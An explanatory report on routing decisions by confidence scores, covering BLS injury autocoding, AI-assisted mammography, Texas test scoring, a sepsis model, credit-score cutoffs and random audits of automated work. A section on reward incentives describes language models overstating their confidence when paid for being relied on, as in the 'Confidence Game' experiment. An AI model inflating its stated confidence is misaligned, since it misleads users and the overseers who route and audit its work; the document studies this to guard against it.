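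To test the classifiers, BLS took 1,000 old cases, hid the original codes and gave each case to three experts in different regions. Any two experts agreed only 70.4% of the time on average, so specialists in the national office settled the disagreements. BLS then used the settled codes to grade both the software and its own original manual codes, which had already been through several reviews.

| Field | Manual process | Older classifier | Neural network | Codes automated in 2019 |
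|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% | 90% |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 88.3% | 91.1% | 94% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 88.4% | 91.9% | 91% |
| Event | 52.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% | 73% |
| Source | 62.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% | 71% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | none | 85.0% | 91% |

The first three columns of figures show each method's accuracy when it codes every case. The neural network made an estimated 39% fewer errors than the manual process.

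In *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, Measure explains how to choose the threshold. For each candidate threshold, analysts combine the machine codes that score above it with human codes for the remaining cases, and compare the result with the answer key. They pick the threshold that gives the best overall quality. This method accounts for human error. Staff got the event code right only 52% of the time, so a machine code with a 60% chance of being right is usually an improvement, unless staff are unusually good at that kind of case. Requiring a score of 0.90 would have made the statistics worse.

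The bureau also moved slowly. According to *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024), it first used the software only to review human work. In 2014 it automated 26% of occupation codes and nothing else. Measure advised holding back a sample of cases and continuing to reassess.

The share of codes assigned automatically has also fallen twice, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025). In 2020 it fell in all six fields, including a drop from 90% to 65% in occupation. In 2023 it fell by 8 to 23 percentage points in the five injury fields but rose in occupation. The table gives no reasons, but Measure had warned in 2017 that new classification systems might force a return to manual coding until the bureau had enough new examples. A fracture has the code 111 in his later slides and 124 in Oh's, so the injury codes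 changed, which probably explains the 2023 drop. BLS could return to manual coding only because it still had people who knew how to do it.

These accuracy figures don't show the current error rate in the automated stream, because the test cases date from 2011 and the figures cover all cases, not just those above the threshold.

### One radiologist or two?

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI score could be used to select which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the program Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

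| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women given the all-clear) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures are from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper that also reports a 44% reduction in reading workload. The other figures are from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

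Interval cancers are the closest equivalent to errors in an automated stream. Screening did not find these cancers, and doctors diagnosed them before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Augmentation or erosion* summarizes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which detection had not declined. The analysis could not measure how many cancers each method had missed, because those take up to two years to appear.

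The researchers had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than the standard rate. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The new method therefore passed narrowly, but the trial doesn't show that it reduces interval cancers. The uncertainty is large even in a trial of this size because interval cancers were rare, with about 82 in one group and 93 in the other.

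A radiologist still looked at every mammogram. The drop in workload implies about 1.12 readings per examination instead of two, so roughly one in eight examinations had a second reader. This is good evidence for reducing human checks from two to one, but little evidence for reducing them from one to none, as happens with the 7,000 automated claim letters.

The trial also tested the routing and the detection support together. Removing a reader shouldn't increase the number of cancers found, so much of the improvement probably came from the support, or from radiologists looking more carefully at examinations with a score of 10. A company that copied only the routing would have no reason to expect better results.

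AJMC (2026) lists further limitations, including that the trial covered only one country and one round of screening. Less experienced radiologists might get different results. The software has also changed since the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, while the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. A hospital that upgraded would keep the same rule, but a score of 10 would select a slightly different group of women.

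### Scoring school tests in Texas

Texas redesigned its state tests, known as STAAR, in 2023 and included six to seven times as many written answers as before. Since December 2023, an automated engine has scored most written answers. Engineers fit the engine, which isn't a large language model, to human scores for each question, starting with about 3,000 answers.

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes a confidence score from a second model, which uses patterns in the scoring engine's output to predict whether the engine's score will match the final human score. People score the tenth of answers with the lowest confidence scores, another tenth chosen at random, and some answers with unusual features. When a person scores an answer, the human score counts.

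In spring 2024 the state scored 9.69 million answers in reading and language arts this way, 71.8% of them by machine alone. About 16% went to people because of low confidence. That share was above 10% because the state retrained the engine during scoring, and each version flagged the 10% of answers with its lowest confidence scores.

| Short answers | Engine matched the human score | Two people matched |
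|---|---|---|
| Random check | 87.1% | 84.8% |
| Low confidence | 72.5% | 78.9% |

The confidence score clearly identified answers that the engine scored badly. Some were hard for people too, but the engine's agreement with human scorers fell much more than people's agreement with each other. These averages also allow a rough estimate for the answers that no person saw. Low-confidence answers made up about 18% of those outside the random check and would account for about two-fifths of the disagreements. The engine would match a person on about 90% of the rest, which leaves perhaps 400,000 short answers with a machine score that a human scorer would not have given. Many of those scores are defensible, since two people also disagree on 15% of answers.

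The comparison is slightly biased in the engine's favor. Up to a quarter of the short answers in the random check were also used to retrain the engine. When two human scorers disagreed, an expert decided the final score, so the engine was compared with a more reliable score than either person was.

A rule based on the lowest tenth also sets the amount of human work but doesn't limit the error rate. If the engine scores next year's questions less accurately, it will still flag a tenth of the answers. The random check would reveal the problem. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that if an engine doesn't replicate human scoring well enough, it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores all affected answers.

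Essays are harder to score. Each gets up to 6 points for ideas and up to 4 for conventions such as grammar. In the random check, the engine matched the human score exactly on 49% to 61% of essays, depending on the grade and the category. It was off by two or more points on 7% to 13%.

The engine automatically gives some essays a zero without applying the confidence rule, including those of eight words or fewer and those that mostly copy the question or reading passage. In spring 2024, these automatic zeros made up about 10% of scores for all essays and nearly 16% for third-grade essays.

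### What do the Texas rescores show?

School districts can ask for a person to rescore a test. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that Dallas submitted 5,420 tests in 2025 and that 35% received higher scores. Statewide, 28% of about 21,600 tests received higher scores. At one Dallas high school, seven students went from failing to passing their English test. The Austin Chronicle reports that rescoring also raised results at 38 schools in Arlington, in some cases lifting a school's rating from F to D.

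The agency replied that these tests are a small fraction of the more than 3 million that students took. It also said that writing scores naturally vary, that districts choose tests for rescoring whose scores are likely to rise, and that people had originally scored some of the disputed answers. In July 2025 a Texas court ruled against districts that had challenged the scoring. Its chief justice wrote that rescoring can show whether the machine and a person agreed, but "not necessarily which one was 'right.'"

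Neither side's percentage is an error rate. Districts choose which tests to submit, and review can raise a score but not lower it. If the engine had no bias and a person would give a different score for ideas on 45% of essays, half of them higher, rescoring a random batch would raise about 22% of the scores, even if districts didn't pick the most promising cases. The statewide 28% is not far above that. The agency's small percentage is no more informative, because nobody rescored most of the other tests.

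The third-grade results are harder to explain this way. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests, and 85% came back with higher scores, nearly 40% of them by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. Statewide, about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted went up. Districts could get high figures by choosing tests carefully, but gaps of 4 points should be rare if the engine was performing as it did in 2024. The best evidence would be the state's random check of third-grade essays for 2025, because those essays weren't chosen for looking wrong.

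Sources disagree about how much labor the system saves. An agency official told The Texas Tribune (2024) that the state had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and would need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. The Austin Chronicle later reported a drop of almost 10,000 scorers, from about 15,000, with net savings of $9.8 million. The two sources may be counting different things.

### A sepsis score that failed an outside test

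The Epic Sepsis Model, built into Epic's hospital record software, scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment matters. Hundreds of US hospitals had the model when Wong and colleagues published an outside validation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63 on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

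The researchers examined an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. The score reached 6 in 6,971 stays, and 843 of those patients, about one in eight, had sepsis. The score stayed below 6 for the other 1,709 patients with sepsis, or 67% of all patients with sepsis.

The absence of an alert meant very little, because a patient's chance of having sepsis was 6.6% before anyone looked at the score and 5.4% if there was no alert. A hospital could still have made the result sound reassuring by reporting that about 95% of patients without an alert did not have sepsis, although the same was true of 93% of all patients. A low error rate in any automated stream can mislead in the same way. The company with the claim letters should compare the error rate above its threshold with the rate for all letters, to see whether the score helps identify errors.

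Doctors and nurses were still looking after these patients, so they may have noticed the sepsis even without an alert. The score also added little to what they already knew, identifying only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. The company later overhauled the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. That advice supports the main lesson of the Michigan study, which is that fitting a score to outcomes, even with hundreds of thousands of patient records, doesn't guarantee that it will work somewhere else. A local check like the one Regulation B requires for purchased credit scores would have exposed the problem.

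### Routing on a language model's own confidence

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong* (Burleigh, 2026) comes closest to testing self-reported confidence on an operational task. Burleigh works at Khan Academy, an education nonprofit whose math tests include short conversations between a student and a chatbot. A scorer decides whether the student has shown understanding of a particular idea. Three experts judged each of 2,100 such decisions, and their majority view served as the answer key.

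A small model made each decision and reported the probability that it was right. If that probability fell below a threshold, a larger model from the same company decided instead. Burleigh chose the cheapest threshold that kept the system's agreement with the experts close to the larger model's. Burleigh measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

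| | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 nano | 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| AUROC of its confidence | 0.857 | 0.757 | 0.678 |
| Threshold | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Sent to the larger model | 7% | 47% | 13% |
| Kappa, small model alone | 0.783 | 0.677 | 0.740 |
| Kappa, with routing | 0.802 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| Kappa, larger model alone | 0.819 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Saving compared with larger model alone | 76% | 49% | 81% |

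Haiku's confidence was good enough to be useful. It was lower on decisions that the experts disagreed on and on those that took them longer. Flash-Lite, which also did worst on Confidence Bench, reported only three values, all near 1, and no threshold brought its results close to the larger model's. A standard threshold of 0.90 would have been a poor choice for all three models, even though they did the same task with the same prompt.

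Burleigh concludes that the quality of the confidence signal determines whether routing works, but the costs suggest that the choice of small model matters at least as much. Haiku alone cost $1.64 per 1,000 decisions and had a kappa of 0.783, while the GPT pair with routing cost about $3.50 and had a kappa of 0.763. Switching to Haiku without routing would have been better than tuning the GPT threshold.

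These results still come from a simulation. Both models scored every decision in advance, and Burleigh then calculated what would have happened at each threshold. The test used one wording of the confidence question and covered seven criteria on which experts mostly agreed. Where the experts were split, the AUROC of Haiku's confidence fell from 0.876 to 0.620. A company whose clerks often disagree about letters should expect an AUROC closer to 0.620.

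The larger models made many mistakes on the cases they received. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of only 0.471 on the 139 decisions that Haiku escalated. Escalating to a stronger model saved money, but many of the hardest decisions would still have been wrong, with no person involved.

A company that wants to use self-reported confidence could add inputs to the logistic correction described earlier, such as the category the model chose and perhaps the length of the letter. It would then route on a score fitted to checked cases, as Texas does.

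## Does the score stay reliable once decisions depend on it?

A score that passes every test before launch can become less reliable once decisions depend on it, because people change their behavior in response. This happened with credit scores and with banks' own estimates of risk. In a 2026 experiment, a language model also became more overconfident when it earned a fee each time a user relied on it. There seems to be no public evidence yet that a deployed model has learned to do this on its own, although some training methods would encourage it.

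### Loans just above a cut-off

During the US housing boom, lenders sold most subprime mortgages to investors through securitization, which bundles loans into securities. Many in the market treated a FICO score of 620 as a dividing line, following guidelines from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Borrowers who score 621 hardly differ from those who score 619, so a sudden change in defaults at 620 must come from how the market treated borrowers on each side of the line.

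*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) uses the credit score cutoff of 620 to test whether lenders check borrowers less carefully when they expect to sell the loan. A 2008 version of the paper covers more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006. Among those with little documentation of income, investors held more than twice as many just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 should have been slightly safer, but they defaulted more often within two years, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point against an average default rate of 5%.

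The paper's explanation is that investors could see the credit score but not what a careful loan officer might learn, such as whether the borrower's job was secure. A lender that expected to sell the loan had little reason to find out. Loans with full documentation left less for a loan officer to discover. The number of these loans that were securitized also doubled at their cut-off score of 600, but defaults did not rise there.

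Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, agree that defaults jump at a credit score of 620 but dispute that securitization caused the jump. If lenders make more loans above 620, the number they sell will rise even if the share they sell stays the same. In data that included the loans lenders kept, the default rate jumped at 620 but the share sold did not. They argue that lenders had adopted 620 as their own screening rule, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required it, and screened applicants below it more closely.

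Keys and his coauthors replied that this analysis mixed two separate markets, one for loans that private investors bought and one for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought. Bubb and Kaufman then showed that 18% of the loans in one sample had moved between the two kinds of owner. They also pointed to one lender's data in that reply, where the share of loans sold rose by only 1.7 percentage points at a score of 620 while the default rate rose by 10 points, from about 12%. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), Keys, Seru and Vig still found an effect among low-documentation subprime loans, through both the share sold and the time it took to sell them.

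Bubb and Kaufman probably have the better argument about the cause, since 1.7 points is a small change to produce such a large effect. The dispute matters less to someone setting a threshold, because on either account lenders looked less closely at loans above the cut-off, and those loans turned out worse than their scores implied.

### When the people behind the data change

*The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) describes a slower version of the problem. In their 2009 working paper, Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitized about 35% of subprime loans, and used it to predict defaults on loans made later, when the share was about 70%. The model predicted a default rate of about 6% for loans from 2004, but the actual rate was 13.9%. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small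 down payments, for whom a loan officer's judgment mattered most.

Falling house prices also caused defaults, especially on the later loans. But about half of the prediction error remained when the researchers accounted for house prices and refitted the model on newer data. A version fitted to the earliest low-documentation loans predicted defaults on those from 1999 and 2000 with an average error of about zero, so the model seems to have failed later because lending changed.

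The closest parallel to self-reported confidence comes from Germany. From 2007, large banks could use their own estimates of a borrower's probability of default to determine how much capital (funding from shareholders) they needed. Supervisors approved these estimates one loan portfolio at a time, so two banks could estimate the same firm's risk in the same year while only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found that the estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower.

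Interest rates on those loans were similar or higher, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk. The underestimates were also worst where a low figure saved the most capital. Yet the banks did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when the new rules began to apply to them. The underestimation was worse for loans issued after the reform, so a reviewer who only compared each borrower's old and new figures would have missed it.

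Something similar could happen to the claim letters without anyone cheating. Suppose clerks used to report bad scans to the mailroom, which rescanned the letters. Once 7,000 letters a month bypass the clerks, the reports stop and the scans get worse. A test before launch would have measured accuracy on the better scans.

### How a reward can favor overstatement

The incentive is easiest to see in a model that a developer trains on the results of its own routing. Suppose an automated letter earns 1 point if the model is right and loses $k$ points if it is wrong, and an escalated letter earns 0. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, automation earns on average

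$$p - k(1-p) = (1+k)\,p - k$$

which is positive when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With $k = 1$, the break-even point is 0.5, whatever threshold the company sets. At the company's threshold of 0.90, the model earns most by reporting at least 0.90 on every letter it is more likely than not to get right. If the company raises the threshold to 0.95, the model earns most by reporting 0.95 on those same letters.

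Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right on 2,000 of the 3,000 letters that now go to staff, and a 40% chance on the rest. Training with this reward would raise the scores of those 2,000 letters above the threshold. Coverage would rise from 70% to 90%, and errors from 560 to 1,160 a month. At $5 a review and $200 an error, and with reviewers who make no mistakes, the company would save $10,000 on reviews but lose $120,000 to additional errors, while the model's total reward would rise by 800 points.

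A penalty of $k = 9$ moves the break-even point to 0.90, which fixes the mismatch. But the reward still depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls. The model could report 0.99 on a letter with a 0.91 chance of being right without reducing its reward, so the score would become a pass-or-fail label that the company couldn't use to choose a stricter threshold later.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in a test's instructions, so that a model answers only when it is at least that confident. Wu, Liu and colleagues tried to train this behavior into a 4-billion-parameter model in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They put a random threshold $t$ in each prompt and penalized wrong answers by $t/(1-t)$. The model refused at nearly the same rate whatever the threshold, and it refused too often even when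 wrong answers carried no penalty.

### Rewarding accurate confidence instead

The squared-error penalty in the calibration reward described earlier, $R = z - (q - z)^2$, removes the reason to overstate the confidence score $q$. Here $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

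The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so a truthful report is optimal. The reward is then $p^2$, so the model also gains by giving the answer most likely to be right.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves both properties and warns that some other penalties for inaccurate confidence lack the second. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, a model that reports a confidence of 0.5 in an answer with a 50% chance of being correct earns 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 on average. It would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which earns 0.

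Wu and colleagues derive the same squared-error reward by averaging a rescaled threshold reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The reward works because a model that doesn't know which threshold will apply can't gain by aiming its score just above a particular threshold.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which were missing. They compared this reward with the usual one, which depends only on whether the answer is right.

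| | Usual reward | With squared-error penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, trained task | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, trained task | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC, trained task | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, six other datasets | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The new reward nearly eliminated calibration error on the trained task, with little loss of accuracy. It also beat a separate classifier that the researchers trained to predict which answers were right. But an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still far too large for a fixed threshold, so a company would have to check such a model on its own letters.

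Wu and colleagues had similar success after they switched to rewarding stated confidence. After training on mathematics, their small model had about the same calibration error on factual questions as Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer of them correctly. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the same reward and also uses the confidence the model expresses in its reasoning.

The penalty may not be enough if the model is also rewarded for automation. If a letter has a 0.89 chance of being right, reporting 0.90 loses the model 0.01², or 0.0001 points, while getting the letter automated earns it 0.78 points when $k = 1$. Even a penalty 1,000 times as heavy would not stop the model from overstating its confidence. Developers who want the model to report its confidence honestly should leave automation out of the reward.

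### Do models overstate their confidence when it pays?

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) reports what seems to be the closest test so far. An LLM earned a fee whenever a user gave it a task, whether or not it succeeded. The user, simulated with a formula, saw the model's reported confidence and either delegated the task or did it herself. If the model failed, it could lose her trust in the next round.

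In one version, the researchers told the model its true chance of success, so it did not have to estimate that itself. It still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They also show mathematically why honesty is unstable in this game. If the user believed every report was honest, she would attribute any failure to bad luck, so the model could overstate its confidence without penalty.

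In another version, the model had to judge its own chances on multiple-choice mathematics questions.

| | Asked directly | Paid for delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Mean confidence on right answers minus wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy of answers reported at 0.90 or above | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The error rate among answers scored above 0.90 rose from 13% to 26%. Recalibration would fix only part of this, because the scores of right and wrong answers also moved closer together. Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who trusted the reporting in the first version would lose 68% of the benefit of delegation. A user who knew exactly how the model overstated its confidence could recover only 29% of that loss.

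The experiment tested one model, and the incentive was part of the game. Asking for a score creates no such incentive. A prompt comes a little closer to creating one if it mentions the 0.90 threshold, as AWS suggests, or says that lower scores go to a slow review queue. The effect of this milder wording is uncertain, but a company can measure it by scoring the same labeled letters with and without the added wording.

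Other evidence suggests that models don't adjust their stated confidence to the stakes by default. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer, gain 1 for a right answer, and get 0 for declining. By the formula above, a model facing a penalty of 100 should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. Stated confidence barely changed with the penalty, and the models almost never declined. This is only weak evidence of honesty, because stated confidence didn't affect the points, so the models had nothing to gain by inflating it.

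The same experiment gives a good reason to keep the routing decision outside the model. On a very hard exam with high penalties, GPT-5-mini's average result, scaled by penalty size, was −0.54 when the model decided whether to answer. Applying the correct threshold to its stated confidence would have raised that to −0.09.

Models can act on their confidence under other conditions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that four models declined to answer more often when their confidence was low. When the researchers strengthened the internal signal for confidence in one of the models, it declined less often, and weakening the signal had the opposite effect. Their prompt urged caution and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, which may explain why these models declined more readily than those Wang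 and colleagues tested.

Acting on confidence doesn't guarantee good decisions. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) inserted one sentence of confidence or doubt into models' reasoning before the models chose whether to answer or call a tool for help. Models used the tool more often after the sentence of doubt than after the sentence of confidence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. The decisions that changed were only about 2 percentage points more likely to suit the model's actual ability than if they had been picked at random.

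Stated confidence may also reflect how committed a model is to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models for their confidence and later asked whether to show the answer to a user or withhold it. In most comparisons, stated confidence predicted this later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities did not consistently predict one better than the other. If Kumaran is right, training a model to commit to answers more readily could raise its scores without making it more accurate, but the study did not test this.

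### Staff who need a case to pass

The evidence about people is stronger. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied 242,011 loan applications at a European bank where software accepted or rejected applications based on data that loan officers entered. An officer couldn't overrule a rejection but could change the data and try again. Officers earned bonuses based on the number and terms of their loans, and lost nothing if borrowers defaulted.

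Loan officers ran the scoring software 442,255 times. They retried applications more often when the first attempt failed, especially near the cut-off, and when the bank tightened the cut-off in January 2009, the jump in retries moved to the new one. One officer lowered a customer's recorded debts from €23,000 to €10,000 and raised her recorded income slightly, and the application passed. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, saw the application fail, and went back to €10,000. Loans with more attempts defaulted more often, so the retries weren't just corrections. The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt.

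Rewording a prompt is a similar kind of retry, but it changes the scores of all 10,000 letters at once. Meyer and colleagues found that even equivalent wordings can change scores enough to alter threshold-based decisions. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that cues about attitude in a prompt raised stated confidence while weakening its link to the model's internal probabilities. A team that tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the highest coverage may therefore unintentionally select for overconfidence. Rules for approving threshold changes won't prevent this unless they also cover prompts. Outsiders who benefit from automatic approval may also learn to write documents that get high scores.

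Managers can get the same result more directly by lowering the threshold. Suppose 1,000 of the escalated letters score between 0.80 and 0.90, and the model is right on 70% of them. A manager with a backlog can lower the threshold to 0.80 and shrink the queue by a third. That saves $5,000 a month in reviews but adds 300 errors, which cost $60,000. The shorter queue is visible the same day, while the errors turn up weeks later in other departments. If the company judges the manager by queue length, the change will look like an improvement.

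## How can an organization tell that a score has stopped working?

The reliable way to tell that a score has stopped working is to have people check a random sample of the automatically handled cases every month. Staff's usual reviews cover only escalated cases, which can look fine while errors increase among the cases nobody reads.

Suppose the company with the claim letters uses a threshold of 0.95. About 5,000 letters a month pass, and the model miscategorizes 1% of them. Staff read the other 5,000 and find that the model miscategorized 1,450. Then the vendor updates the model, and 500 letters that would have scored just below the threshold now score above it. The model miscategorizes 200 of those.

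| | Before the update | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 50% | 55% |
| Model's error rate on letters that staff read | 29% | 27.8% |
| Errors in the automated stream | 50 | 250 |
| Error rate in the automated stream | 1% | 4.5% |

The company can see only the first two rows, and both have improved.

### Why the escalated letters are no guide

Researchers call this a selective-labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases get a recorded outcome. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalizing it for machine learning in 2017. A related problem in medicine, verification bias, arises when doctors confirm a disease only in the patients they chose to test. Lenders use reject inference to deal with a similar gap in outcomes for applicants they refused.

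Analysts can't correct this sample by giving more weight to the kinds of cases it underrepresents, as they often can with a lopsided sample. Letters above the threshold are never read, so the sample contains none to weight.

An AI agent's accuracy on cases escalated to a person can differ greatly from its accuracy on the rest. In a small fraud experiment in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an escalation rule sent two of 60 cases to a person. The agent had been wrong on both, so measuring its accuracy on escalated cases alone would have given zero, but it was right on 67.2% of the other 58.

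The distortion can also make a good model look bad. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulated the monitoring of a hospital model whose alerts affected which outcomes became known. The model's apparent ability to separate higher-risk from lower-risk patients fell by up to 20%, which is perhaps enough for a team to scrap it wrongly. The paper's remedy was to add some randomness to the selection.

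Reviewing only the cases where two automated checks disagree has a similar flaw. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, this misses cases where both checks make the same mistake, so the sample also has to include ordinary cases.

### How much does a random audit catch?

Each month the company draws 300 of the 5,000 automated letters at random, and clerks check them. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of finding at least seven errors is

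$$P(X \ge 7) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{300}{k}\,p^k\,(1-p)^{300-k}$$

At a 1% error rate, clerks should find three errors a month on average, and the formula gives about a 3% chance that an alarm set at seven errors will sound falsely. If the rate rises to 3%, they should find nine on average, and the alarm has just under an 80% chance of catching the rise in any given month.

| True error rate | Average errors found | Chance of an alarm in one month |
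|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 3% |
| 2% | 6 | 39% |
| 3% | 9 | 80% |

If the error rate doubles to 2%, the audit will probably miss the change in the first month but has a 78% chance of catching it within three months. The chance of a false alarm is small in any month but reaches about one in three over a year, which is tolerable if the first response to an alarm is another 300 checks. At $5 per check, the audit costs $1,500 a month, while a rise to 3% adds 100 errors costing $20,000 in total.

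Audit results also go out of date. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past checks alone can't guarantee anything about current errors, because the same records could precede a current error rate of zero or 100%. An organization therefore has to assume a limit on how fast its error rate can change, and Deng builds that assumption into the test. For example, if the organization assumes that its error rate can rise by at most 0.4 percentage points a month, and its checks are half a month old on average, it should add 0.2 percentage points to its upper estimate of the error rate.

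Checking also uses the staff time that automation was meant to save. Deng simulated audits on three sets of financial-crime data. The system automated 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% of cases, but people still had to look at 24.1%, 46.0% and 43.1%, including audits. On the third dataset, audits must have taken up about 24% of all cases, more than the 19% that went to people for a decision. Checking the claim letters takes a much smaller share of the work, because 300 checks are only 3% of the monthly mail.

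### Getting more from the same 300 checks

**Oversampling.** If most errors score just above the threshold, clerks can check more letters there. Suppose 1,000 of the automated letters score just above 0.95 and 4.6% of them are wrong, while only 0.1% of the other 4,000 are. The overall rate is still 1%. The company checks 200 letters from the first group and 100 from the second, then weights each error by the inverse of its letter's chance of selection, $\pi_i$:

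$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{5000}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{checked}} \frac{e_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 if the model got the letter wrong. An error near the threshold counts as 5 errors, and an error higher up counts as 40. The standard error of the estimate falls from 0.57 to 0.39 percentage points. Matching that improvement with random checks would take about 650 of them.

Oversampling near the threshold leaves fewer checks for the top of the scale, where self-reported confidence is most likely to mislead. If the error rate among the 4,000 high-scoring letters jumped to 2.6%, there would be a 7% chance that the 100 checks of those letters found no errors. An ordinary random sample would include about 240 of those letters and would almost certainly find some errors. Oversampling is worthwhile only if earlier audits show that errors cluster near the threshold.

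Sequential testing lets the company check for a rise in errors as clerks review about 14 letters a day, instead of waiting for the end of the month. The company keeps a running number that starts at 1 each month. It multiplies the number by 3 (0.03/0.01) for each error and by 0.98 (0.97/0.99) for each correct letter. These ratios are how much more likely each result is at a 3% error rate than at a 1% rate. If the true rate is 1% or less, the chance that the number reaches 20 during the month is at most one in 20, however often anyone looks.

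The test raises an alarm at four errors in the first 50 letters, five in the first 100, seven in the first 200 or nine in all 300. If an update pushed the error rate to 10% at the start of a month, the test would have at least a 75% chance of raising an alarm within the first four working days. It is less sensitive to a slow rise, because it needs nine errors in 300 instead of seven.

**A threshold that moves.** Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use random checks to adjust the threshold automatically. A person reviews every case below the threshold $\tau$, plus a random share $\gamma$ of the cases above it. After each case, the threshold changes by

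$$\tau_{t+1} - \tau_t = \eta\,(1 - \pi_t - \alpha)\,\frac{e_t H_t}{\pi_t}$$

where $\eta$ is a step size, $\alpha$ is the share of the model's errors that may escape review, $\pi_t$ is the chance of a review and $H_t$ is 1 if a review took place. For the claim letters, 50 of the model's 1,500 monthly errors escape, so take $\alpha$ = 0.033, with $\gamma$ = 0.06 and $\eta$ = 0.001. An error found by a random check then raises the threshold by 0.015, and an error among the escalated letters lowers it by 0.00003. In a normal month, the three increases roughly cancel the 1,450 decreases.

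Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of escaped errors approaches the target even if the scores are badly calibrated or conditions change. The gap is at most $(1/\eta + 1/\gamma)/n$ after $n$ errors. With these settings, the guarantee is useless in the first month and still allows a gap of 5.6 percentage points after a year. A larger step tightens the guarantee but moves the threshold sharply after every error found.

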